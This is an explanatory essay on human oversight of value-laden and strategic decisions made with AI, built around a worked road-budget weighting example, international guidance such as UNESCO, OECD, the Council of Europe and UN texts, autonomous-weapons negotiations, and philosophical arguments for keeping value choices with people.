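# Human judgement in value-laden and strategic decisions made with AI

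## What makes a decision value-laden or strategic, and what oversight means

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score job applicants, read medical scans, select welfare claims for investigation and advise on budgets. International guidance on AI ethics recommends that people keep some of these decisions for themselves, especially those that are irreversible, concern life and death or affect basic rights, and that people deliberate when values conflict. Lawmakers have turned parts of this guidance into duties of human oversight, meaning any arrangement by which people supervise an AI system and can correct, refuse or stop it. Researchers disagree about whether such oversight works and how much people should decide themselves. Much of that disagreement depends on the kind of decision the system helps with.

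### Decisions that the facts do not settle

Some questions have answers that someone can check. A second radiologist can reread a head scan to see whether it shows bleeding, and a surveyor can count the vehicles that cross a bridge each day. The check may be slow or expensive, but it is clear what it would mean for an AI system to be wrong.

A value-laden decision is one that the facts alone cannot settle, because each option serves some values better and others worse. Two councillors can accept every traffic count in a report and still disagree about which road to repair. Better data may narrow their disagreement or clarify exactly what it is about, without ending it.

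A strategic decision sets goals or commits large resources, shapes many later decisions and is hard to reverse. Strategic and value-laden decisions overlap a good deal but are distinct. Deciding which nurse works on a public holiday is value-laden, because seniority may favour one nurse and family need another, but it is hardly strategic. A port's decision about how deep to dredge is strategic, yet it may depend mostly on a forecast of ship sizes rather than on values. Strategic decisions are hard to check because the result arrives years later and nobody observes what the other option would have brought.

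*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers, for the choice of research questions, the objection that values are facts too and that a good enough AI system could learn them. The paper grants that an AI might understand human values perfectly, but argues that values are not fixed facts awaiting discovery and that such choices get their authority from human deliberation, however accurately a machine could predict the result. A prediction of how residents would vote on a road budget can be checked by holding the vote. Whether the city may act on the prediction and skip the vote is a separate, value-laden question. The definition used here does not depend on which view of values is right, because it requires only that the available facts leave the choice open.

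### One budget, two roads

Suppose a city can afford to repair only one of two roads. Road A carries commuters into the centre. Road B is the only paved route to a district where few households own a car. An AI system scores each road from 0 to 1 on traffic (how much travel the repair would ease) and access need (how heavily residents depend on the road). Road A scores 0.9 for traffic and 0.2 for access need. Road B scores 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for access need.

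To rank the roads, the system has to combine the two numbers. Let w be the weight on traffic, somewhere between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for access need:

Score of A = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

Score of B = 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.6w

| Weight on traffic (w) | Road A | Road B | First in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.72 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 | A |
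| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.42 | A |

The scores are equal when 1.3w = 0.7, so the ranking flips at a w of about 0.54. Choosing A over B gains 0.6 points of traffic and gives up 0.7 points of access, so Road A ranks higher only if the city thinks a point of traffic is worth more than seven sixths of a point of access. Sensors don't measure that ratio. The city could survey residents about what it should be, but someone would still have to decide whether to follow the survey and whose answers to count.

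Values are easiest to see in the weight, but they also affect other parts of the exercise, such as the list of options. Suppose that a temporary patch on both roads would cost the same as one full repair and would score 0.65 on each criterion. Its total would be 0.65 whatever the weight, which is higher than the total for either full repair when w is between about 0.42 and 0.64. If the staff who set up the exercise listed only full repairs, nobody reading the ranking would learn that the patch was possible.

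The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of weight. If the system counts vehicles, a full bus adds no more to the traffic score than a car carrying only its driver. Suppose that counting passengers instead would raise Road B's traffic score from 0.3 to 0.6. Its total would become 0.9 − 0.3w, and the value of w at which the decision flips would rise from 0.54 to 0.70. A city that kept w at 0.6 would now repair B.

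A cut-off that admits only roads with a traffic score of at least 0.4 removes Road B before the ranking starts, whatever the weights. A minimum of 0.25 for access need would likewise remove Road A. Adding the scores is also open to argument, because it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on the other. A planner who thinks that no district should fall too far behind might instead compare the roads by their worst score, and would then choose B (0.3 against 0.2) without using weights.

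With w at 0.6, the official who has to approve the result sees Road A at 0.62 and Road B at 0.54. She checks the traffic counts, access figures and arithmetic, which are all correct, and signs. Whoever set w at 0.6 had in effect already picked Road A. That may have been an analyst who configured the software a year earlier, or a vendor whose default setting nobody changed. The official can still override the system's recommendation and choose B. But unless the screen shows her the weight and the value at which the ranking reverses, she cannot tell whether she is correcting an error or disagreeing with a policy.

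*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in government agencies, uses the term "values laundering" for the general danger that a choice between values passes for a neutral calculation. Something similar already happens in recruitment. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes in *Meaningful human involvement* how software scores applicants using weights that the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability. The ICO does not count setting up the model as human involvement in the decision about a particular applicant, because the set-up happens long before anyone applies. The road case has a similar gap between setting the weight and making the decision. The analyst who chose the weight did not know which roads it would favour, and the official who knew the roads never saw the weight, so neither of them chose between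 commuters and the district without cars.

A scoring formula has a weight that an auditor can read and a council can vote on. If the city instead asks a general-purpose chatbot which road to repair, the answer may come with reasons, but there is no such number. The auditor would have to vary the facts in the question and see when the recommendation changes.

A single repair is a modest decision, but the choice of w becomes strategic if the city adopts the same weight for a ten-year maintenance programme. Businesses and families settle along the roads that stay in good condition, so traffic on those roads grows and raises their traffic scores in the next round.

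### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Definitions of human oversight tend to assume that something may go wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement by at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm rarer and less severe. They include judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. Still, measuring oversight by the harm it prevents suits a missed haemorrhage better than the choice between the two roads, where repairing either one leaves somebody worse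 off than repairing the other would have.

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, names three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With humans in command, people decide whether, where and for what purpose to use the system, and can withdraw it.

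The guidelines made "human-in-command" one of the three standard forms, but the phrase is older. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions, had called for a human-in-command approach in its May 2017 opinion *Artificial Intelligence*. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained in the EESC's press release that, beyond technical control, people should determine "if, when and how" AI enters daily life, including which tasks they hand over to it.

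*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to aviation, where the user has to prevent unintended harm, and to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise the consequential act. Machine learning added another meaning, in which people's responses become training data. A vendor and a regulator can therefore both promise a human in the loop but expect that person to do quite different jobs.

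Baum and Laux offer a sharper test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), based on whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person was in the loop. If it would, and the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the result, the person was on the loop. Someone who watches attentively and lets a sound decision pass still contributes, because they would have resisted a defective one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that, on this account, oversight in the full sense belongs on the loop. An official whose signature the process needs is then part of what someone else should oversee.

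In the road case, an official in the loop signs each repair order. An engineer on the loop lets the system issue orders and halts the ones that look wrong. A council in command decides whether a scoring system should rank roads at all, what it should measure and what the weight w should be. The first two arrangements can leave the weight unchanged for years. They also become harder to sustain as systems do more on their own. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI models or agents interact. An agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps with little or no approval along the way. A council in command does not have to follow each step, but it will not know when to use its power if it never looks at the results.

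### Automation bias and meaningful oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, describes it as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a high-risk system's output. It requires providers to supply such systems in a form that helps overseers stay aware of this tendency. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They add that psychologists explain automation bias largely through attention, and that its causes include tiredness, workload, training and screen design.

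Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the bias affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Researchers have since tested for it in people working with AI, including radiologists reading mammograms.

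All of this assumes there is a right answer against which to count errors. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify the true outcome that an unbiased person would have reached. If the official accepts w = 0.6 because it is the software's default, she has deferred to the machine, but no later measurement will show that her decision about the road was wrong. It is just as hard in such a case to prove the opposite error, rejecting sound advice because a machine gave it.

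Oversight is meaningful when overseers have the understanding, time and authority to change the outcome. MoveTheNeedle.news's *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), an article about new UN guidance for cities, lists the same conditions and discusses a similar road case.

Understanding an AI system usually means knowing what it can do, where it fails and how to read its output. For a value-laden decision, it also has to include knowing the weights behind a ranking, which options were left out and how easily the ranking would change. An official could be an expert on road surfaces without knowing any of this.

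Lack of time can turn a real review into a formality without anyone intending it. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who is trained to review every applicant's score but concentrates on the candidates marked green and rejects those marked red after a glance. In the regulator's view, the red candidates received a solely automated decision, even though a person rejected them. The EDPS therefore asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift.

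Overseers can have plenty of expertise and still lack authority. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. In the road case, an official may well have permission to choose B this year but not to change w.

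### An official, a governing body, the public

Who should hold the power to change w is partly a question about institutions. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, several people share oversight. An operator checks single outputs, a domain expert takes borderline cases, and developers watch how the system behaves over time. When they applied the framework to a hiring system, they found that sharing oversight could make it unclear which of two formal overseers was responsible.

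Adding reviewers works best when there is something to verify. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Each person can check the match by comparing the face with a photograph. When two officials read the same ranking of roads, either can catch a wrong traffic count, but both still rely on the weighting built into the ranking.

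A governing body, such as a city council or a company's board, can set the weight itself, give reasons and answer for the result. It also has to choose whether to set the weight before or after seeing the scores. Waiting lets councillors see what they are giving up, but it also lets them tilt w towards a road in their own ward and gives them more opportunity to favour their friends. If staff present one ranked list an hour before the vote, the councillors know no more than the official did.

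The public can take part through elections, consultations or a vote on the budget itself, and residents can challenge decisions that affect them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that trade-offs between values need a democratic legitimacy that no technical system can supply, however capable it is. The paper proposes that AI clarify what is being decided, but warns that AI's framing could manipulate the debate. Public deliberation takes considerable resources, and *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* notes that communities already reserve it for sufficiently important decisions. A city might hold a vote on the weight for a ten-year programme, but it will not hold one on every pothole. A resident's appeal against a single repair can expose a wrong traffic count, but it does not by itself reopen the choice of w.

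## What international guidance reserves for people

International guidance on AI seldom covers who should set a weight such as w. It mostly lists kinds of decisions that people should not leave to AI. Nearly all of these texts are recommendations, so a government can ignore them without breaking the law.

The fullest international guidance is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2021). UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021 for its member states to apply voluntarily. UNESCO also offers it as guidance to companies and anyone else who builds or uses AI.

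### The final decision

The main rule, in paragraph 26, is that "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose effects are understood to be irreversible or difficult to reverse, and to those that may involve life and death. UNESCO does not define the phrase. On the plainest reading, a person has to make the final decision, which puts that person in the loop. An AI system may still gather the evidence, rank the options and recommend one.

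The paragraph does not specify how much time or knowledge the person needs. The official who approved Road A after checking the arithmetic would have made a final human determination in the literal sense, even though the weight had already fixed the ranking.

The phrase "difficult to reverse" is broad. A city can reopen a school it closed, but only at some cost and after many of the families have moved away. The rule also depends on somebody recognising beforehand that a decision will be hard to reverse. If the staff who install a system treat every output as routine, they will see no reason to involve a person at the end.

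The same paragraph also covers the earlier choice of whether to use AI at all. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights and should have rigorous scientific foundations. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should assess whether adopting AI is appropriate before they consider which method to use, and should prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations. Deciding whether to use AI is a form of oversight by people in command. UNESCO rejects any use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, so final approval by a person would not make such a system acceptable.

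Under paragraph 36, people may rely on AI because it is effective, and may cede control "in limited contexts", but the choice to do so and the ultimate responsibility remain theirs. For example, a transport authority could let software time the traffic lights, provided that the authority still answered for the results. Under the same paragraph, people should not, "as a rule", cede life and death decisions to AI.

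Those three words leave room for exceptions, which UNESCO does not list. A plausible one is an implanted defibrillator, which must shock a failing heart within seconds, without waiting for a doctor. Paragraph 26 has no such qualifier, and the easiest way to reconcile it with this exception is to treat the cardiologist who implanted the device and chose its settings as having taken the final decision. That seems sensible for defibrillators, but it moves the "final" decision from the end of the process to the beginning. By the same reasoning, the analyst who set w could claim to have taken the final decision on every road in the city.

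UNESCO is stricter about medicine. Under paragraph 123(e), people should "always" take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist them. This covers a prescription for hay fever as well as a heart operation. Paragraph 63 is looser about courts, where judges may use AI in their deliberations as long as states uphold human oversight and judicial independence.

A few months before the Recommendation was adopted, Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights and digital policy organisation, welcomed the life-and-death rule but called for stronger language. It wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights. Under that wording, cancelling a benefit would always need a human decision, even if an appeal could restore the payments within weeks.

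### Conflicts between values, and the public as overseer

UNESCO comes closest to addressing the choice between two roads in paragraph 11, on tensions between values. The paragraph recommends assessing each situation in context, with regard to proportionality and in compliance with human rights. This will typically mean engaging a broad range of stakeholders and using social dialogue, ethical deliberation, due diligence and impact assessment. Any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

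UNESCO is referring here to tensions between the Recommendation's own values and principles. In paragraph 38's example, an organisation may need to balance transparency about its system against privacy, safety or security. The road decision only partly fits this description. A councillor could argue that fairness and inclusiveness, both in the Recommendation, favour the district where few people own cars. The commuters' interest in a faster journey is harder to express in those terms, although it is an ordinary reason to repair a road.

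UNESCO does not specify in paragraph 11 who decides if stakeholders still disagree after careful deliberation, or propose a vote or any other way to settle the disagreement. It also does not exclude AI from the discussion. A city could use a chatbot to summarise residents' objections and still follow paragraph 11, even though the summary might affect which objections the council took seriously.

In paragraph 35, UNESCO says states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, at every stage of the system's life. It infers that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate", as well as oversight by individuals. This does not quite follow, because a company can identify a responsible manager without involving the public. But the conclusion matters for value-laden decisions, because a reviewer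 may be fully accountable for her work and still have no mandate to favour one district over another.

Other paragraphs make this public oversight more specific. Governments should set up ethical impact assessments that help citizens take part and are open to the public where appropriate (paragraph 53). Data protection authorities and other public bodies should monitor the social and economic effects of AI in sensitive areas such as welfare and law enforcement (62). People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to take their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision (38). States should not give AI systems legal personality, because responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons (68).

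In paragraph 51, UNESCO also calls for research into how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions. The findings would matter for paragraph 26, because if a recommendation can change what the person making the final decision cares about, leaving that decision to them protects human judgement less than it seems to.

### Rights, overrides and a treaty not yet in force

In 2022 the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System*, which govern those organisations' own use of AI. The principles extend the life-and-death rule to other decisions that affect fundamental human rights. They are also more specific than UNESCO about human oversight, requiring that people be able to decide whether, when and how to use a system, and to override its decisions. A later UN model policy covers how to put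 the principles into practice.

The wider rule matters for aid agencies. Suppose one uses AI to select families for food parcels. Staff can correct a wrong refusal the following week, so the decision may not count as hard to reverse. But it clearly affects a family's right to food, so the 2022 principles require a person to be involved. If there are 800 parcels for 1,000 eligible families, however, any list will leave out some families with the same right. The principles require people to make the choice between them but do not specify whether to favour the largest families, the sickest or those who have waited longest.

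The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, does not reserve any class of decision for people in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Instead, organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", that suit the context and the state of the art. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it.

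The 2019 version of the OECD text used the phrase "capacity for human determination" here. When ministers revised the text in May 2024, they replaced the phrase and extended the safeguards to cover misuse and unintended use. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The change moves the emphasis from making the decision to supervising the machine. An override lets someone stop a faulty scoring system, but the text gives no particular reason to step in when a system ranks Road A first because somebody set w at 0.6, since that system is working as its owners configured it. People harmed by the result should at least receive enough information to challenge it.

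A treaty could turn some of these recommendations into obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention* (2025) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 8, states must have adequate oversight requirements that fit the context and the risks. Article 19 concerns public discussion of important questions that AI raises. The convention also has chapters on legal remedies and risk management, but it does not list decisions that only people may take.

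The convention is also not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but no other ratification. Its most recent entry is Albania's signature in June 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once enough states have ratified, there is a waiting period of at least three months. Even if that happened in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

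How the convention applies to the private sector will vary by party. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act.

### A toolbox for cities

In November 2026, United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a UN initiative, launched a toolbox for city leaders and a set of guiding principles. The first pilot cities are Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad, according to U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*, and the organisers are inviting other cities to test the guidelines in 2027 and help shape the next release.

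Cities should define the public problem before they choose a technology, identify who might gain or lose, and assign responsibility throughout the project. As MoveTheNeedle.news describes it, the toolbox recommends a "traffic light" approach, with light safeguards for routine tasks such as transcription and much stricter ones where AI affects legal rights, public safety or essential services. It recommends human rights impact assessments, independent reviews and mandatory consultation with affected groups for higher-impact uses, which include allocating housing, managing welfare benefits and operating critical infrastructure. Residents should also have a human contact for essential services, and their complaints should reach someone with the authority to act.

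Under UNESCO's paragraph 26, a person is involved at the final decision, whereas this consultation can begin while the city is still designing the system. If the city classed its road-ranking software as higher-impact, it would have to consult the district without cars, and residents could object to w before the software produced any rankings. The city might not class it that way. Roads affect safety and access to services, but a busy department could just as easily classify the software as maintenance scheduling.

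### The use of force

UNESCO's Recommendation covers ethical questions only within the agency's mandate, so its life-and-death rule does not settle what armies may do. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, recall that Secretary-General António Guterres called machines able to take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". He wants international law to prohibit them. The General Assembly stressed in two non-binding resolutions (78/241 on autonomous weapons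 and 79/239 on military AI more broadly) that international law applies to military uses of AI.

The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most of the participating governments disagreed, arguing that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol.

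The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which is accurate only if "regulations" includes voluntary ones. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

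The consensus rule explains much of the gap between how many states favour rules and what they have achieved. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, also counted 98 states at the Geneva conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A few opponents can block a text in Geneva, but not in the General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote.

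The wording negotiators choose will matter as much as its legal form. A rule against killing without human involvement might be easy to satisfy, since somebody always switches the weapon on. A commander who activates a weapon that then selects its own targets over several hours is in much the same position as the cardiologist with the defibrillator, except that he may not know whom the device will affect. Meaningful human control presumably requires more, such as knowing the area and being able to call off an attack.

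The demand on nuclear weapons is simpler, but the countries making it cannot enforce it. In early December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already endorsed part of this in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even so, a president who alone can order a launch may depend on an AI system to interpret radar and satellite data, and may have only minutes to question its output.

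### The texts compared

| Text | Legal force | Decisions reserved for people | What the person must be able to do | Who that person is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Voluntary | Those that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death; diagnosis and treatment | Take the final decision; review and correct decisions that affect rights | Usually unspecified; a designated staff member for complaints; the public, "as appropriate" |
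| UN system principles, 2022 | Internal rules for UN organisations | Life and death; other decisions affecting fundamental human rights | Decide whether, when and how to use AI; override it | Unspecified, within UN organisations |
| OECD Recommendation, as revised in 2024 | Not binding; a political commitment | None | Override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | Unspecified; the organisations and individuals behind the system must provide for it |
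| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on its parties once in force | None listed | Depends on each party's oversight requirements | Left to each party |
| UN cities toolbox, 2026, as described by MoveTheNeedle.news | Voluntary guidance | None listed; stricter safeguards for legal rights, public safety and essential services | Assess recommendations, explain choices and act on complaints | City officials, after consulting affected groups in higher-impact cases |
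| Autonomous weapons: General Assembly resolutions and the Geneva talks | Resolutions not binding; form of the new instrument undecided | Still under negotiation; the Red Cross wants human control over the use of force | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation |
| Appeal on nuclear weapons, 2026, as reported by WGAU | Political appeal | Control of nuclear weapons | Keep the weapons under control | Unspecified, within nuclear-armed states |

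### Where budgets and strategies fit

Outside the military, only the UNESCO and UN system texts reserve whole classes of decision for people. They identify these decisions by whether they are irreversible, involve life and death, or affect rights. Neither has a class for strategic decisions or requires people to decide how a budget is divided. They therefore seem to cover budget and policy trade-offs only indirectly.

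That claim is too strong for some strategic decisions. A port that dredges its harbour cannot easily undo the work, so paragraph 26 applies directly, whatever the decision is called. The rule may add little in that case, because a board or council would normally vote on the project anyway. It could matter more when officials divide up money that a council has already approved and nobody votes on the details.

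Paragraph 26 is harder to apply to choices that become irreversible gradually. If the city repairs Road A now, it can still repair Road B next year, so no single repair looks final. But if the weight w favours busy roads for ten years, the businesses and families that move to those roads as a result will not move back when a new council changes w. The rule would cover this case only if someone treated adopting the weight as the decision, rather than each repair that follows from it.

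It is just as unclear how the life-and-death test applies to budgets. Moving money from ambulances to cancer screening will probably change who dies, although nobody can name the people in advance. UNESCO applies its rule to decisions that "may involve" life and death, which can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading could cover most of a health budget and a good part of a road budget, and would require a final human decision so often that officials might start signing without much thought. The narrow reading would cover only decisions about identifiable people, such as whether to withdraw a patient's treatment, and would leave out some of the largest choices that governments make.

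Rights rule out some options. If repairing Road A meant that no ambulance could reach the district behind Road B, the city would face a serious human rights objection. But where both options are lawful and neither violates anyone's rights, a rule about rights does not rank them. Most budget decisions are probably like this.

In paragraph 79, UNESCO says that states should ensure that AI in economic planning, infrastructure management and other areas of development adheres to the Recommendation's values and principles. The road budget therefore falls within the Recommendation's scope, but the paragraph does not reserve the decision for anyone.

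UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, in paragraph 53, is a more promising route because it covers algorithms and design processes and allows citizens to take part. A city that took the assessment seriously could publish the weight w, and the value of w at which the ranking reverses, before buying the software. However, UNESCO presents the assessment mainly as a way to predict consequences and reduce risks, and gives participating citizens no power to change the weight.

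## The case for reserving value choices to people

UNESCO asks that a person make the decision when its effects may be irreversible or fatal. Some philosophers and religious leaders go further and argue that people themselves should choose between values, even when an AI system would choose just as well. They start from different premises and do not all want to reserve the same decisions for people.

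### Choosing and calculating

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. It understood nothing, and he was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can.

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He thought that tasks such as sentencing an offender or treating a psychiatric patient call for a wisdom about human affairs that people gain by living a human life, and that a computer's intelligence, however great, remains alien to human concerns. He concluded that nobody should give computers such tasks. He also urged great caution about uses with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side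 effects, 45 years before UNESCO's paragraph 26. In the road case, working out 0.2 + 0.7w is deciding in his sense, and settling on w is choosing.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research whom Weizenbaum had attacked in the book, called it "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. A more specific objection is that living a human life does not guarantee wisdom, since some judges sentence out of prejudice. A system that has processed a thousand letters from residents of the district behind Road B may be a better source on the district than a councillor who has always owned a car. Today's systems also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which makes it harder than it was in 1976 to call their output alien.

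Weizenbaum could reply that he was writing about what computers ought to do, so better output does not refute him. But if performance is irrelevant, he needs another reason why a person should choose, because the need for wisdom seemed to be about performance.

### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a reason for reserving value choices to people that does not depend on whether people or AI perform better. She defines a hard choice as one in which one option is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses an example of two desserts to argue that the difficulty is not just a lack of information.

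A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, improving the pie with a dollop of whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie and still not find it tastier than the sorbet, in which case the sorbet and the plain pie were not equal. The diner is not missing a fact either, because the diner is the authority on what tastes good to them. Chang says the desserts are on a par: they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

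The same test works on the roads. At the weight where the ranking flips, about 0.54, both roads score 0.577. If Road A's traffic score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the formula puts A ahead by 0.011. A councillor who has thought hard about both roads might still be just as undecided after that small improvement. In that case the roads are on a par for her, and no value of w describes her view. A ranked list cannot express it either. The sorbet is on a par with both the plain pie and the pie with cream, but the pie with cream is better than the plain one, so the sorbet has no single place on the list.

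In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang maintains that when the reasons run out in a hard choice like this, the relation between the options never by itself permits tossing a coin, and the chooser has to commit. According to the summary of her account in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, people commit by putting themselves behind some feature of an option, and thereby make it more valuable. They can also drift into an option without committing to it. In her view, machines can never commit, so a person has to make the commitment.

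Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and put them to people, rather than restricting AI to advice. She doubts that any government could enforce such a restriction, and points out that banks' algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage. A UK research grant for AI safety supports her work on these machines, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she described the danger of the present approach as a distortion of values, because a system that forces a ranking on options that are on a par misrepresents them, and does so at scale. Her argument reserves fewer decisions for people than it may seem to, because many choices between different values are easy, such as whether to repair a collapsing bridge or resurface a car park.

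A minority of philosophers think that hard choices have a right answer that people cannot see. If they are correct, a better AI system might find it. Chang replies with the example of a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. The patient is the authority on which is worse and may still find that neither is. This argument works well for pains and tastes, but it is weaker for decisions about roads, where nobody has that kind of authority. Chang extrapolates from the first kind of case to the second.

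Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, but criticises Chang for not specifying which kind of AI she means or why it fails. Wang attributes the failure to engineers building agents to optimise. One method combines all the objectives into a single number, which assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The other lists every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. That list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, so two options can appear on it without the choice between them being hard. Wang adds that chatbots need separate treatment because they can at least state that a choice is hard.

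Referring every hard choice to a person will not always work. A self-driving car selects a path at every time step, trading safety against comfort and progress, and no passenger could approve each one. Wang explores combining several systems in an ensemble instead. A crude version would be enough for the road budget. The city could run the ranking with every weight that councillors consider reasonable, say from 0.4 to 0.7, and refer the choice to the council whenever the winner changes. This would flag ordinary disagreement about w as well as parity, but a council should probably discuss both.

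Public decisions raise a further problem for Chang's account, whose main examples are careers and marriages. An official's commitment to the commuters does not make Road A more valuable to the families behind Road B. A city can commit itself only through a procedure that its residents have reason to accept.

### Reasons owed to residents

A public trade-off binds even people who voted against it, and they cannot opt out. The argument from legitimacy is that good results alone do not justify this power. Whoever holds it must also give those people reasons they can understand, and they must have a way to remove the person who holds it. Voters cannot remove an AI system in an election, so on this argument it should not make the trade-off.

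John Danaher made an influential version of the argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He worried that opaque systems might bring better results through procedures that citizens could neither follow nor influence, and he was pessimistic about both resisting and accommodating them. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies algorithmic power, asks what power is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. Even a system that divides a budget wisely and by a consistent method may have no right to make that decision.

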